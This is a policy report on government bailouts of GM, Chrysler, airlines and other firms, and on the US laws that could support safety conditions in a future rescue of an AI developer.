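A rescue could give an AI developer's former shareholders some of their shares back each time outside evaluators confirmed a safety improvement. Like Fiat, the developer would then have a reason to aim for the test result, so officials would need a test that was harder to pass without improving safety.

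### Production, pay and fuel economy

The Treasury also obtained promises about American production. Chrysler agreed either to build in the United States at least 40% of the vehicles it sold there, or to keep its American output at 90% of the 2008 level. GM agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep its American output at 90% of the level in its own business plan. GM's promise could run through 2014, even if it had repaid its loans. American output rose as car sales recovered after 2009, and there is no sign that the Treasury ever had to enforce either promise. Both promises probably required little more than the companies already intended to do.

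TARP's pay limits had more effect. In April 2010 GM paid off the last $4.7 billion of its Treasury loan, largely with Treasury money held in escrow, but the pay limits continued because the Treasury still owned shares. A bank's managers could end the limits by raising capital and repaying the Treasury. GM's managers could not make the Treasury sell, so the limits lasted until it sold its last shares in December 2013. Public ownership can therefore keep a condition in force longer than a loan can, as long as the government does not sell its shares quickly.

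The new fuel-economy standards had a different legal basis. Obama announced them on May 19, 2009, between the two bankruptcy filings, and regulators completed them the next year. The target was an average of 35.5 miles per gallon for new cars and light trucks by the 2016 model year. The standards also applied to Ford and Toyota, which had not taken TARP money, and companies that repaid their loans still had to comply.

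The rescue may have made GM and Chrysler less willing to fight the standards. But California was seeking permission to set its own standards, which gave every carmaker a reason to prefer one national rule. The standards covered whole fleets and affected far more cars than the Dart milestone did.

### An owner that would not manage

The administration announced four rules for companies in which it owned shares. It would sell the shares as soon as practicable. It could set conditions at the start of a rescue but would not interfere in daily operations afterward. It would not put government employees on the boards. It would vote only on major questions, such as the choice of directors.

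Environmental campaigners wanted the rescued companies to build greener cars. Bloom replied that using GM or Chrysler "as an instrument of broader government policy" was inconsistent with making them profitable and independent. He gave the same answer to people who wanted the companies to buy more American parts.

He had good reasons. Members of Congress would have tried to save plants in their own districts, and private investors would have avoided a company that took orders from politicians. Courts also generally hold that a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company, and sometimes to its other owners, so the union trust or the former bondholders might have sued if the Treasury had used its 61% of GM to order something unprofitable. A condition written into the new company's founding documents would have been legally safer, since the other owners would have received their shares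 on those terms.

The Congressional Oversight Panel doubted that the Treasury could keep its distance from the companies and still change their culture as Rattner's team intended. It suggested moving the shares into an independent trust, like the one that held the government's 77.9% of AIG. A trust would have better protected GM from political pressure, but trustees with a duty to get the best return would have had even less reason than the Treasury to ask about public safety.

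### Congress and the dealers

The policy soon met resistance over car dealers. GM and Chrysler thought they had far too many. Chrysler sold fewer cars in the United States than Toyota but had many more dealers, and in 2008 its dealers lost an average of $3,431 each. State laws usually let a carmaker drop a dealer only for good cause, but bankruptcy let the companies get around those laws. Chrysler dropped 789 of its nearly 3,200 dealers, and GM told about 1,300 of its 6,000 that they would have to close by the end of 2010.

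Bloom said that his team had not decided which dealers should close, but a lender can influence closures without choosing the dealers. The team had criticized GM's plan partly for its large network of underperforming dealers, and a 2010 SIGTARP audit found that the Treasury had encouraged the companies to close dealers faster without giving enough thought to the jobs that would be lost.

Dealers are local employers in almost every congressional district, and the Chrysler dealers facing closure employed more than 40,000 people. In July 2009 the House voted to make both companies restore their old contracts with dealers. The administration objected that this would overturn a court-approved bankruptcy and scare off private investors. Congress passed a milder law in December that gave the dealers a right to binding arbitration. In March 2010 GM offered to take back 661 dealers.

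Congress had therefore changed the result of a rescue to help a well-organized group, only months after the court approved it. Officials who rescue an AI company likewise cannot guarantee that Congress will leave the terms in place. Lawmakers could remove a safety condition as easily as they helped the dealers, especially if the condition eliminated jobs in many districts and its benefits were hard to see.

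### What the public paid and recovered

| Recipient | Public investment | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GM | $49.5 billion | About $39 billion |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion | About $11 billion |
| GMAC, a lender to car buyers and dealers | $17.2 billion | About $19.6 billion |
| All TARP support for the industry | About $80 billion | About $70 billion |

The total loss was between $9 billion and $10 billion. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office had expected a loss of $40 billion, according to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*. Bloom had told the panel that the best measure of the rescue's success was whether taxpayers got their money back, and they did not get all of it back.

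The Bush administration had estimated that a collapse would eliminate 1.1 million jobs in the near term. If that was right, the rescue cost less than $9,000 per job saved. But the administration had a reason to choose a high figure, since it was asking the public to accept a rescue, and some of the workers would have found other jobs.

### The ignition switch

While the Treasury was reorganizing GM's finances, some company engineers were investigating crashes in which airbags had failed to open. The cause was an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, disabled the power steering and airbags, and left the driver without full braking assistance.

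GM had evidence of the problem from the beginning. In 2002 the engineer responsible approved the switch although it did not meet GM's own specification. By 2005 GM had received reports of Chevrolet Cobalts stalling on the road. Managers treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, rejected possible repairs as too slow or expensive, and had dealers warn drivers about heavy key rings.

In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so later investigators could not easily tell that the part had changed. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbags' failure in a fatal crash. In May 2009, about two weeks before GM filed for bankruptcy, its engineers reviewed data from crash recorders and found that in some of the crashes the ignition had not been in the "run" position.

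GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and had recalled about 2.6 million by the end of March. The company at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. Kenneth Feinberg, who had earlier set pay at the rescued companies, ran its compensation fund and accepted claims for 124 deaths. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. It admitted that it had hidden the danger from its safety regulator from about the spring of 2012 until the recall. For most of that period the Treasury was still one of its largest shareholders.

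### The shield in the sale order

The bankruptcy court had let GM sell its assets to a new company, New GM, "free and clear" of most old claims. New GM first planned to take on no injury claims involving cars sold before the bankruptcy. After objections, it accepted responsibility for accidents that happened after the asset sale, even in older cars. A Cobalt driver injured in 2010 could therefore sue New GM, while someone injured in the same model in 2008 could claim only against what remained of the old company.

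When the recalls began, people excluded by that line sued anyway, as did owners whose cars had lost value. Stoelker (2016) estimated in *Second Circuit* that as much as $10 billion was at stake. In 2015 the bankruptcy judge blocked many of the claims, but the federal appeals court in New York largely reversed that ruling in July 2016. According to Justia's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), the appeals court held that old GM knew about the defect, or should have known with reasonable diligence, and so should have notified the affected owners directly, by mail or something similar. Because it had not, enforcing the sale order against them would deny them due process.

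New GM had argued that notice would have changed nothing, and Dechert's *General Motors* (2016) points out that the claimants could not name any objection to the sale that others had not already raised and lost. But a sale of this kind is also a negotiation, and the claimants had lost their chance to take part in it. The Treasury wanted a quick sale and needed people to keep buying GM's cars. If news had come out in June 2009 that GM had hidden a deadly fault, the Treasury might well have agreed to pay the victims, as it had already given way on later accidents.

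ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, noted that the ruling let the lawsuits go ahead without deciding whether New GM was liable for the old company's conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear GM's appeal in 2017. In 2020 the owners' claims for lost value were settled for about $120 million, a small fraction of the amount originally at stake.

### Whether public ownership helped or hindered

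A lawsuit, rather than public ownership, brought the defect to light. Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in Georgia in March 2010. An engineer working for her family's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that GM had changed the part. Because she died after the sale, her family could sue New GM. If the company had kept its original terms, which excluded all claims over older cars, the case might never have got far enough for the engineer to examine the switches.

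It is harder to show that public ownership delayed the discovery of the faulty switch. GM started hiding the problem years before the rescue. Toyota, which the US government never owned, paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal case over hiding safety defects. GM's directors apparently did not learn about the switch until February 2014, so a government employee on the board would probably not have heard about it either. The Treasury had chosen or kept ten of the new company's first directors. Most had run large businesses or investment firms, and none specialized in car safety.

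The government also had a conflict of interest. The safety regulator belonged to the Department of Transportation, whose secretary was a member of the president's task force on the carmakers. The regulator decided against opening an investigation into the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and again in 2010. The 2007 decision came before the rescue, so ownership cannot explain it. The 2010 decision came while the Treasury owned most of GM, but no public evidence shows that anyone at the Treasury or the White House influenced it or knew about the switch.

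GM decided on the recall less than eight weeks after the Treasury sold its last shares on December 9, 2013. The timing looks suspicious, but coincidence is a reasonable explanation, because GM's investigation had been moving toward a recall since an outside expert confirmed the change in the switch in autumn 2013. Nobody can say whether GM would have acted sooner under private owners, since there is no comparable carmaker that had the same defect but was not rescued.

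The Treasury missed an opportunity to make GM tell its safety regulator about every open investigation into a fatal crash. In May 2009 GM could not have survived a month without the Treasury, and its engineers had the crash data. Rattner's team examined GM's brands, dealers, labor costs and sales forecasts in detail, but the Treasury was acting as an investor, and its loan terms did not require this disclosure. The requirement would have cost almost nothing, though it might not have worked, since GM's engineers did not yet fully understand the fault and some of its staff were hiding what they knew.

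## Standard conditions for a whole industry: the pandemic rescues of airlines and other companies

The Treasury negotiated with GM and Chrysler separately. In the spring of 2020, almost every American airline lost most of its customers at once, and passenger numbers in April were 96% lower than a year earlier. Congress set the same rescue terms for the whole industry in the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act of March 27.

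### The payroll grants

The act provided $32 billion for wages and benefits: $25 billion for passenger airlines, $4 billion for cargo airlines and $3 billion for contractors such as caterers and baggage handlers. Two later laws raised the total to $63 billion, of which the Treasury paid out $59 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). American, Delta, United and Southwest received nearly $43 billion of this.

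The Treasury based each grant on the company's payroll, whether or not the company planned layoffs. Recipients accepted several conditions with different end dates. The National Law Review and *The CARES Act*, from the pilots' union ALPA, both summarize these conditions.

| Condition in the first round | End date |
|---|---|
| No involuntary layoffs or cuts in pay rates | September 30, 2020 |
| Continued service to the cities an airline already served | September 30, 2020 |
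| No dividends or share buybacks | September 30, 2021 |
| No raises for people paid more than $425,000 | March 24, 2022 |

The protection for workers, which was the purpose of the grants, ended first.

Congress also barred the Treasury from making aid depend on reopening union contracts, as the flight attendants' union AFA (2020) told its members. In its 1979 rescue of Chrysler, by contrast, Congress had required the company's union to give up $462.5 million.

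The law let the Treasury decide what financial compensation to require. Airlines and unions both tried to keep it low, according to the Washington Post's *Taxpayers spent billions bailing out airlines* (2021). The Treasury explained in *Treasury Announces Payroll Support to Aid Employees of Small Passenger Air Carriers* (2020) that passenger airlines receiving $100 million or less would pay nothing, because it judged that their promises on jobs and service already benefited the public enough. Larger airlines owed the government 30% of anything above $100 million, in ten-year notes, and the publicly traded ones also issued warrants worth 10% of the notes. A publicly traded airline that received $1.1 billion therefore owed $300 million, issued warrants worth $30 million and kept the other $800 million.

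In 2024 the Treasury auctioned nearly all the warrants from the payroll program for $483 million, less than 1% of what it had paid out. The Chrysler warrants had brought in about a quarter of the amount guaranteed. The notes worked better as an incentive to repay early. They charged 1% interest for five years and then two percentage points above a market rate, and Southwest and Delta made large repayments just before the rate increased.

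### The end of the layoff ban

The large airlines kept their promise on layoffs until it expired. On October 1, 2020, the day after the ban ended, they furloughed about 32,000 people, almost all at American and United, according to One Mile at a Time's *US Airlines Will Recall Furloughed Workers In $15 Billion Aid Deal*. In December Congress funded a second round of aid, which required airlines to recall these workers and keep them until the end of March 2021. A third round extended the ban to the end of September.

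Airlines could still encourage workers to leave. Passenger airlines had the equivalent of 456,000 full-time employees in January 2020 and 377,000 in December, a fall of 17%. About 50,000 workers retired early or took a voluntary exit package that year, and 100,000 took unpaid leave. Delta furloughed nobody in October, but its employment was 30% lower at the end of the year than in January.

Some contractors found an easier way around the layoff ban, which took effect only when a company signed its aid agreement. Several ground-handling companies laid people off before signing and still collected aid that Congress had based on 2019 payrolls, and the Treasury allowed it, according to a House committee report described in FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid*. Starting the ban on the day the bill passed would have closed this gap.

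Supporters had argued that the grants would keep airlines ready to fly when passengers came back. But according to *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget* (de Rugy and Leff, 2022), from the free-market Mercatus Center, American paid its pilots to stay at home without keeping their training up to date, so it later had too few qualified pilots for its schedule. The contract required American to employ the pilots but not to keep them qualified. De Rugy and Leff oppose bailouts in general, but they do not blame the grants for the flight cancellations of 2022, and they think the first round probably made them less severe.

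The rule on service was weaker. An airline could cut most of its flights to a city, and in some cases less than one flight a day was enough to comply. The Transportation Department also granted exemptions. Shortly before the rule expired, while Congress was debating more aid, American announced that it would stop flying to 15 cities, Good Morning America reported. *The Economic Case against a Second Airline Payroll Bailout* (de Rugy and Leff, 2020) reports that some of the airports were in the districts of House transportation committee members, several of whom then supported a second round of aid. It adds that American agreed to keep serving Stillwater, Oklahoma, in exchange for three lawmakers' support for the subsidies.

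American Airlines used the end of a condition as an argument for more aid. An AI developer whose aid was running out could do the same by announcing that its outside safety assessors would have to leave.

### The cost of each job saved

Estimates of the cost per job saved differ widely, mainly because they assume different numbers of layoffs without the aid. The lowest estimates come from dividing the aid by the number of workers covered. Cranky Flier's *Despite Mass Airline Layoffs Looming, the Feds Should Stop Funneling Money* calculated $110,000 per airline employee at an annual rate, or about $55,000 for the six months of the first round. That equals the cost per job saved only if every employee would otherwise have lost their job.

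De Rugy and Leff looked instead at the second $25 billion that the airlines requested in the autumn of 2020. They estimated that about 35,000 workers were at risk, and that paying them for six months would cost $1.75 billion at $100,000 a year each. Southwest planned no furloughs but would have received another $3.3 billion.

| Payment to passenger airlines | Jobs assumed saved | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
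| First round, $25 billion | All 453,000 | $55,000 for six months |
| First round, $25 billion | 300,000 (hypothetical) | $83,000 for six months |
| Requested extension, $25 billion | 35,000 | $715,000 for six months |
| Second round as passed, $15 billion | 32,000 | $469,000 for four months |

The last two figures are somewhat higher than the net cost, because the large airlines have to repay about 30% of the money. Subtracting that share lowers them to roughly $500,000 and $330,000, which is still several times what the workers earned.

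The first round of aid looks much better. Amel, Lee and colleagues (2020), consultants making a case for more aid, argued that without the first round airlines would have had to furlough the overwhelming majority of their staff. De Rugy and Leff (2022), who argued against more aid, also wrote that airlines would have had to furlough most employees. By October 2020 the airlines had cut costs and borrowed privately, so many fewer jobs depended on the grants.

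These calculations do not show who ended up with the money. As in the bank rescues, the aid freed companies' own cash for other uses, and *Lessons Learned from Support to Business during COVID-19* (Chodorow-Reich, Iverson and Sunderam, 2023) warns that shareholders may have been the real beneficiaries. The paper also notes that economists have barely studied the airline grants, partly because it is hard to find a comparable large airline that received none.

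In 2021, Congress created a smaller, more carefully targeted program for aircraft manufacturers. The government paid up to half the wages of a selected group of workers, limited to a quarter of a company's US workforce, and the company had to pay the rest to claim the subsidy. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General judged the program well run in *DOT Has Effectively Managed the Aviation Manufacturing Jobs Protection Program* (2023).

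An AI rescue with uniform terms could waste money, as the later payroll grants did. If the government paid every developer to admit outside testers, most of the money might go to companies that already did. Officials would learn more by asking how many additional tests the payment bought.

### Loans that airlines hardly used

The CARES Act also authorized up to $29 billion in loans to airlines and related businesses. A borrower had to show that it could not get credit elsewhere, give the Treasury warrants or other compensation, and keep at least 90% of its workforce until September 30, 2020, "to the extent practicable".

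In these loans, Congress fixed one weakness of the bank rescues. The ban on dividends and buybacks and the limits on executive pay lasted until a year after the borrower had repaid, so managers could not escape the pay limits immediately by refinancing, as bank managers had done in 2009.

Stricter terms also gave airlines a reason not to borrow from the Treasury, which offered $21.2 billion but paid out only $1.9 billion. In September 2020 it announced loan agreements with seven large airlines, including American and United (*Treasury Concludes Loans to Seven Major Airlines*, 2020). United could eventually borrow up to $7.5 billion but drew only $520 million, which it repaid the following April. It had already raised nearly $7 billion from private lenders, using its frequent-flyer program as collateral. Delta raised $9 billion in the same way and took no Treasury loan.

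The payroll grants helped make this possible, because an airline is a safer borrower when the government is paying its workers. The Treasury had thus helped give the airlines a better alternative to its own loans. Delta's chief executive later told investors, "We've proven that governments will be there for us if ever needed again." If investors believe him, the government will have less bargaining power in the next crisis.

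### Boeing's bond sale

Boeing was already in trouble before the pandemic. Regulators had grounded its best-selling plane, the 737 MAX, in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. In mid-March 2020 the company called for at least $60 billion in public and private credit for American aerospace manufacturers, including government loan guarantees. Congress then set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses critical to national security, partly because lawmakers thought Boeing might need a loan.

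On March 23 the Federal Reserve announced that it would use its emergency powers to buy corporate bonds. The next day Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said that if the government insisted on an equity stake, the company would look at its other options. On April 30 Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors and said it did not plan to seek government money.

Boeing's shareholders were probably better off because the company refused a Treasury loan. If the Treasury had lent Boeing the entire $17 billion for five years, at one percentage point less than bond investors charged, Boeing would have saved $850 million in interest. But under the rules for airline loans, it would also have had to issue warrants worth $1.7 billion and accept limits on pay, dividends and layoffs.

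Boeing might have been able to sell some bonds without the Fed. But Chodorow-Reich and his coauthors report that the extra interest investors demanded from highly rated companies fell sharply after March 23. Other news was also moving the markets, so some studies compared bonds the Fed could buy with bonds it could not. They found a smaller effect, though this method may miss part of the benefit if the Fed's announcement calmed the whole market. Boeing itself attributed the demand for its bonds partly to federal support programs.

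The Fed had offered to buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt and bought only about $15 billion. It never lent to Boeing directly, so it had no contract through which to impose conditions. In an AI crash, a similar offer would help companies whose bonds investors already trust, such as Alphabet and Meta, and could let them avoid any safety terms attached to a Treasury loan. A heavily indebted neocloud would find it harder to avoid those terms.

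Officials lost a chance to make safety reforms a condition of a loan to Boeing, but they kept their power over the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration did not let the plane carry passengers again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software involved in the crashes. The agency could insist on this because airlines may not fly a plane without the agency's approval, regardless of how easily the manufacturer can borrow.

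### The loan to a trucking company

Boeing took none of the national-security money, and most of it went unused. The Treasury lent $736 million to 11 businesses, including $700 million to the trucking company YRC, later renamed Yellow. YRC carried freight for the Defense Department, but its credit rating was already well below investment grade before the pandemic.

The Congressional Oversight Commission, a panel created to monitor the CARES Act loans, questioned whether YRC was critical to national security and whether its use of the money fitted the program's purpose. YRC had neither a top-priority defense contract nor a security clearance for its facilities, the Treasury's standard tests, but it qualified on the defense secretary's recommendation. When the company shut down in 2023, other trucking companies took over its freight, which supports the Commission's doubts.

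The conditions did not last long enough to protect many jobs. YRC and the Treasury agreed on the four-year loan on July 8, 2020, but the requirement to keep 90% of the workforce ran for only 12 weeks after that. About 30,000 people worked for the company, by then renamed Yellow, when it closed.

Officials had estimated that the loan would cost the government 45.6% of the principal, but Yellow sold its property and repaid the loan with interest. The government's good collateral protected the public's money but did not save the company. Yellow went bankrupt, and the Treasury's stake of almost 30%, once worth more than $200 million, became worthless.

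An AI company could claim to be critical to national security more easily than a trucking company. A rescue law that used this category would need to define it more strictly, or officials could use it to help almost any large developer.

### Climate conditions in Europe

European governments had also rescued their airlines with more than €30 billion by April 2021. The Congressional Budget Office says these governments generally attached no conditions, and names France's environmental goals for Air France as an exception. Austria also set climate terms. Such climate terms are a useful comparison for AI safety terms because lower emissions, like safer models, mostly benefit people outside the company.

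In May 2020 France supported Air France with €7 billion in loans. Banks lent €4 billion, most of which the state guaranteed, and the state lent the other €3 billion. The airline was to stop flying domestic routes that a train could cover in less than two and a half hours, except for passengers connecting to other flights. It was also to halve emissions from most of its other domestic flights by 2024, use 2% sustainable fuel by 2025, and cut its emissions per passenger-kilometer to half their 2005 level by 2030.

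Air France closed its routes from Paris-Orly to Bordeaux, Lyon and Nantes, which anyone could check in the timetable. The French state could press for compliance as both lender and shareholder, but it announced no specific penalty for missing the emissions targets. Air France-KLM, the parent company, finished repaying the guaranteed loan in 2023, before any of the targets fell due.

Much of this would probably have happened anyway. The domestic network had lost about €200 million in 2019, and Air France was already planning to shrink it. By 2023 demand for its domestic flights from Orly had fallen by 40%, as business travelers switched to trains and video calls. The airline had also already adopted the 2030 target in 2019. That target allows total emissions to grow, since an airline that halves its emissions per passenger-kilometer while tripling its traffic emits 50% more.

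The rescue terms bound only Air France, so a low-cost rival could have taken over the abandoned routes. France prevented this with a 2021 law, in effect from 2023, that banned all airlines from flying short routes with a good rail alternative. In practice, the ban covered the same three routes. It probably reduced emissions very little, but it applied whether or not Air France still owed the state anything.

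Austrian Airlines, a subsidiary of Germany's Lufthansa, received €150 million in aid and €300 million of largely state-guaranteed loans in June 2020. It agreed to meet emissions targets and to replace flights with trains on journeys of less than three hours. It ended flights between Vienna and Salzburg and sold seats on trains instead. The government could also easily check that the flights had ended. But the airline had already replaced its Vienna–Linz flights with trains in 2018, so the condition may only have brought forward a change that made commercial sense.

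Germany's €9 billion rescue package for Lufthansa included hardly any specific climate conditions. The government bought 20% of the company, put two people on its supervisory board and restricted dividends and managers' pay. Lufthansa also had to offer rivals some of its takeoff and landing slots at Frankfurt and Munich.

The demand for the slots came from the European Commission. EU governments need its approval for most large subsidies, and it can order a company to pay back illegal aid, so it could legally enforce conditions on competition. Its pandemic rules required little more of large companies than a report on how the aid served climate goals.

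Even this oversight was slow. In May 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's approval, partly because the Commission had not properly checked whether Lufthansa could borrow privately. By then Lufthansa had repaid the aid, and Germany had sold its last shares at a total profit of €760 million.

Comparing the airlines gives a rough idea of what the climate terms achieved. By the end of 2022, Air France-KLM and Lufthansa had each promised to cut emissions relative to traffic by about 30% between 2019 and 2030, although only Air France's rescue had come with detailed climate terms. New EU rules and investor pressure affected both companies and probably explain more of these promises than the climate terms did.

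### Why some conditions held

Companies complied with the layoff ban and the French route closures because officials could easily detect violations. A furlough affects a named worker, and a closed route disappears from the timetable. Unions had every reason to report violations, so the Treasury did not need many inspectors. It had more trouble checking spending that only the recipients could see, because it relied on companies to certify their own payroll figures. By September 2024, it had recovered nearly $150 million in improper payments.

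The length of a condition also has to match its purpose. The layoff ban's first end date was clear, but it came long before passengers returned. Air France's targets outlasted the loan that was supposed to give France bargaining power.

Compliance can also mean that a condition required very little, as with Chrysler's energy plan. The railway terms were easy to enforce partly because the flights were losing money or had good alternatives. In an AI rescue, officials would need to find out what the developer had planned before the talks began, and pay only for changes to that plan.

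## What US law allows without a new act of Congress

The Treasury funded its 2008 and 2020 rescues under laws that Congress passed during each crisis. Its authority to make new commitments under TARP ended on October 3, 2010, and its authority to make new loans under the CARES Act ended at the close of 2020. An administration that wanted to rescue an AI company without a new act of Congress would have to use laws written for bank panics, currency crises, military supply and energy projects.

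### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve can supply the most money. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act sets no dollar limit and lets the Fed lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of its Board agree. Before 2010, the Fed could lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation", as the Congressional Research Service notes, and used this power to rescue the insurer AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act now requires the Fed to lend through programs "with broad-based eligibility".

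Under the current text, published by the Federal Reserve, a program does not qualify if it is meant to help a single company avoid bankruptcy. The Treasury secretary must approve each program in advance. Borrowers must be solvent, provide good collateral and be unable to get adequate credit from banks. In 2015 the Board added that at least five companies must be eligible. The Federal Reserve (2015) told Senator David Vitter that it had also decided to treat a company as insolvent if it had generally failed to pay its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days.

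A program can still be limited to one industry. In March 2023 the Fed opened one for banks and other deposit-taking institutions, as the National Law Review described. Thousands of institutions were eligible for that program, but one for frontier developers would barely reach the minimum of five, and it would be obvious which of them needed it.

The law gives the Board some room to impose safety conditions. The Board can make its loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" it prescribes, and it must tell Congress about any requirement affecting pay, dividends or "any other corporate decision", so Congress evidently expected the Fed to impose such requirements. But the purpose of these programs must be to provide liquidity, or ready cash, to the financial system, and a borrower could argue that testing AI models is unrelated to that purpose. The Fed has also been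 reluctant to set such terms itself. In its 2020 lending program for mid-sized companies, the limits on pay and dividends came from the CARES Act, and the Fed asked borrowers only to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep their workers.

It is unclear whether the Fed can demand shares in return for a loan. In 2008 it lent AIG $85 billion and took almost 80% of the company. A former shareholder, Starr International, sued, and in 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had no authority to take the shares. The court awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court found that the claim belonged to AIG, not Starr, and threw out the ruling.

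### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934 to steady the dollar. With the president's approval, the Treasury secretary can use it to deal in gold, foreign currencies, securities and other credit instruments. The law requires these transactions to be consistent with American commitments on exchange rates, and rescuing an AI developer has no obvious connection to those commitments.

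Past secretaries have interpreted their powers broadly, though. In September 2008 the Treasury made up to $50 billion from the fund available to guarantee money-market funds. Congress soon barred it from offering such guarantees from the fund again but did not change the secretary's other powers. In 2023 the Treasury offered up to $25 billion from the fund to cover losses on the Fed's program for banks.

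In an AI slump, the fund would most plausibly be used in a similar arrangement, with the Fed lending and the fund absorbing the first losses. In 2025 the fund had more than $200 billion of assets, but most of them were special drawing rights, a reserve asset of the International Monetary Fund that the Treasury cannot simply spend at home. The law does not mention safety or any other public purpose as a condition of help. But it makes the secretary's decisions final within the government, so no other agency could overrule a secretary who added safety terms.

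### Orderly liquidation

Dodd-Frank also created a procedure for closing a large financial company outside ordinary bankruptcy. The Treasury secretary can start it after consulting the president, usually on the recommendation of two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The secretary must find that the company's failure would seriously threaten US financial stability and that no private solution is available. The FDIC then takes control of the company.

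Apart from bank holding companies and firms the Fed already supervises, a company generally qualifies as a financial company only if it earns at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities. OpenAI sells subscriptions and CoreWeave rents out chips, so both fall far short of that threshold. A developer's debts to banks and insurers don't make it a financial company, however large they are.

The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep operations going, but it must liquidate the company and remove the managers responsible for the failure. Shareholders receive money only after everyone else. If the assets do not cover the Treasury's loan, the FDIC must collect the rest from creditors who received extra payments and from other large financial firms. These requirements prevent much of the moral hazard of a bailout, but liquidation would be a poor way to impose lasting safety rules, because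 the company that agreed to them would cease to exist.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law most likely to help a frontier developer directly. Title III lets the president use loan guarantees (section 301), loans (section 302), and purchases or other incentives (section 303) to support production needed for national defense.

The U.S. Code sets fairly strict rules for guarantees. Except during a national emergency, the company must provide security worth at least 20% of the loan, and the president must find that the company cannot borrow on reasonable terms and is reasonably likely to repay. The government may not use a guarantee "primarily to prevent" a bankruptcy unless the president certifies that the bankruptcy would directly and substantially harm defense production. Congress must receive this certification, with detailed reasons, at least ten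 days in advance.

Direct loans are easier in some respects. The section on loans contains no such bar on lending to prevent bankruptcy. It also lets the president lend on whatever terms he "deems necessary", which is the clearest permission for safety conditions in any of these laws. The president must make detailed findings about repayment only during a declared national emergency. This is the reverse of the rule for guarantees and may be a drafting error, but it is the current text.

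The larger obstacle is money, because an appropriations act must cover the expected cost of the loans in advance and limit their total amount. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, that cost is roughly the present value of the expected losses. In the neocloud example, the government expected to lose 12% of the principal, so $1 billion from Congress would support about $8.3 billion of loans. If officials expected to lose 45.6%, as they did on the loan to the trucking company YRC, the same $1 billion would support $2.2 billion.

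The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress provided $1 billion for the Defense Production Act (DPA) in its 2025 budget law. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 but had already planned to spend much of that on missiles, chemicals and minerals.

Presidents have interpreted "national defense" in the Defense Production Act broadly enough that it would probably cover AI. On October 22, 2026, Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defense (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). He also waived some of the usual requirements of section 303 (the law firm Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that administrations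 of both parties now use the law to subsidize favored industries. His criticism is fair, but the same flexibility would help an official who wanted to rescue a developer quickly.

Title III expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again. It would have ended on September 30, but a stopgap funding law extended it. President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The new date appears in the bill's draft text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Title III lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. If it lapsed again, officials would be unable to make new Title III loans to a company that ran out of cash during the lapse.

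### Energy, military technology and chips

The Energy Department can lend for power plants, power lines and related projects. In November 2025 it backed a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor the company owns at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft's data centers. Neither company was close to failure, but the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites the loan as evidence that a bailout of the AI industry has already started.

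A safety condition in that loan would bind Constellation, an electricity company that trains no AI models. The department could try to require Constellation to sell power only to AI companies that accepted outside testing, but Constellation had already signed its 20-year contract with Microsoft in 2024. The department would have to set such a condition before the power was sold.

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to suppliers of technologies the military needs. Its first lending program offered loans of $10 million to $150 million for equipment. The 2025 budget law gave it $500 million to support as much as $100 billion of loans for critical minerals and related industries, which allows for an expected loss of 0.5%. If the office lent to companies as risky as the neocloud in the earlier example, $500 million would cover about $4.2 billion of loans. The eligible technologies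 include microelectronics and edge computing, so a chip supplier would qualify more easily than an AI developer.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to build and modernize American factories for chips, chip materials and chipmaking equipment. Factories that make AI chips can qualify, but data centers that buy the chips cannot. The Commerce Department has already promised most of the money. The act shows how Congress can back a policy condition with a penalty. Recipients may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the department can take back the whole award if they do.

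### How the government got its stakes in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration acquired shares or other rights in a growing number of companies, including Intel, MP Materials and US Steel, without new legislation. The main terms of these three deals below come from a summary by SAN, a news outlet, with some details from the companies' announcements.

| Company | Legal basis | What the government received | Control |
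|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | CHIPS Act awards and a related military chip program | Almost 10% of the shares for $8.9 billion | No board seat, and it votes with Intel's board on most questions |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | Section 303 of the Defense Production Act | $400 million of preferred stock and a ten-year warrant, together worth an effective 15% stake | Largest shareholder, with little say in daily business |
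| US Steel | National security review of foreign takeovers | One golden share, at no cost | Veto over plant closures and moves of production or headquarters, and the right to name one director |

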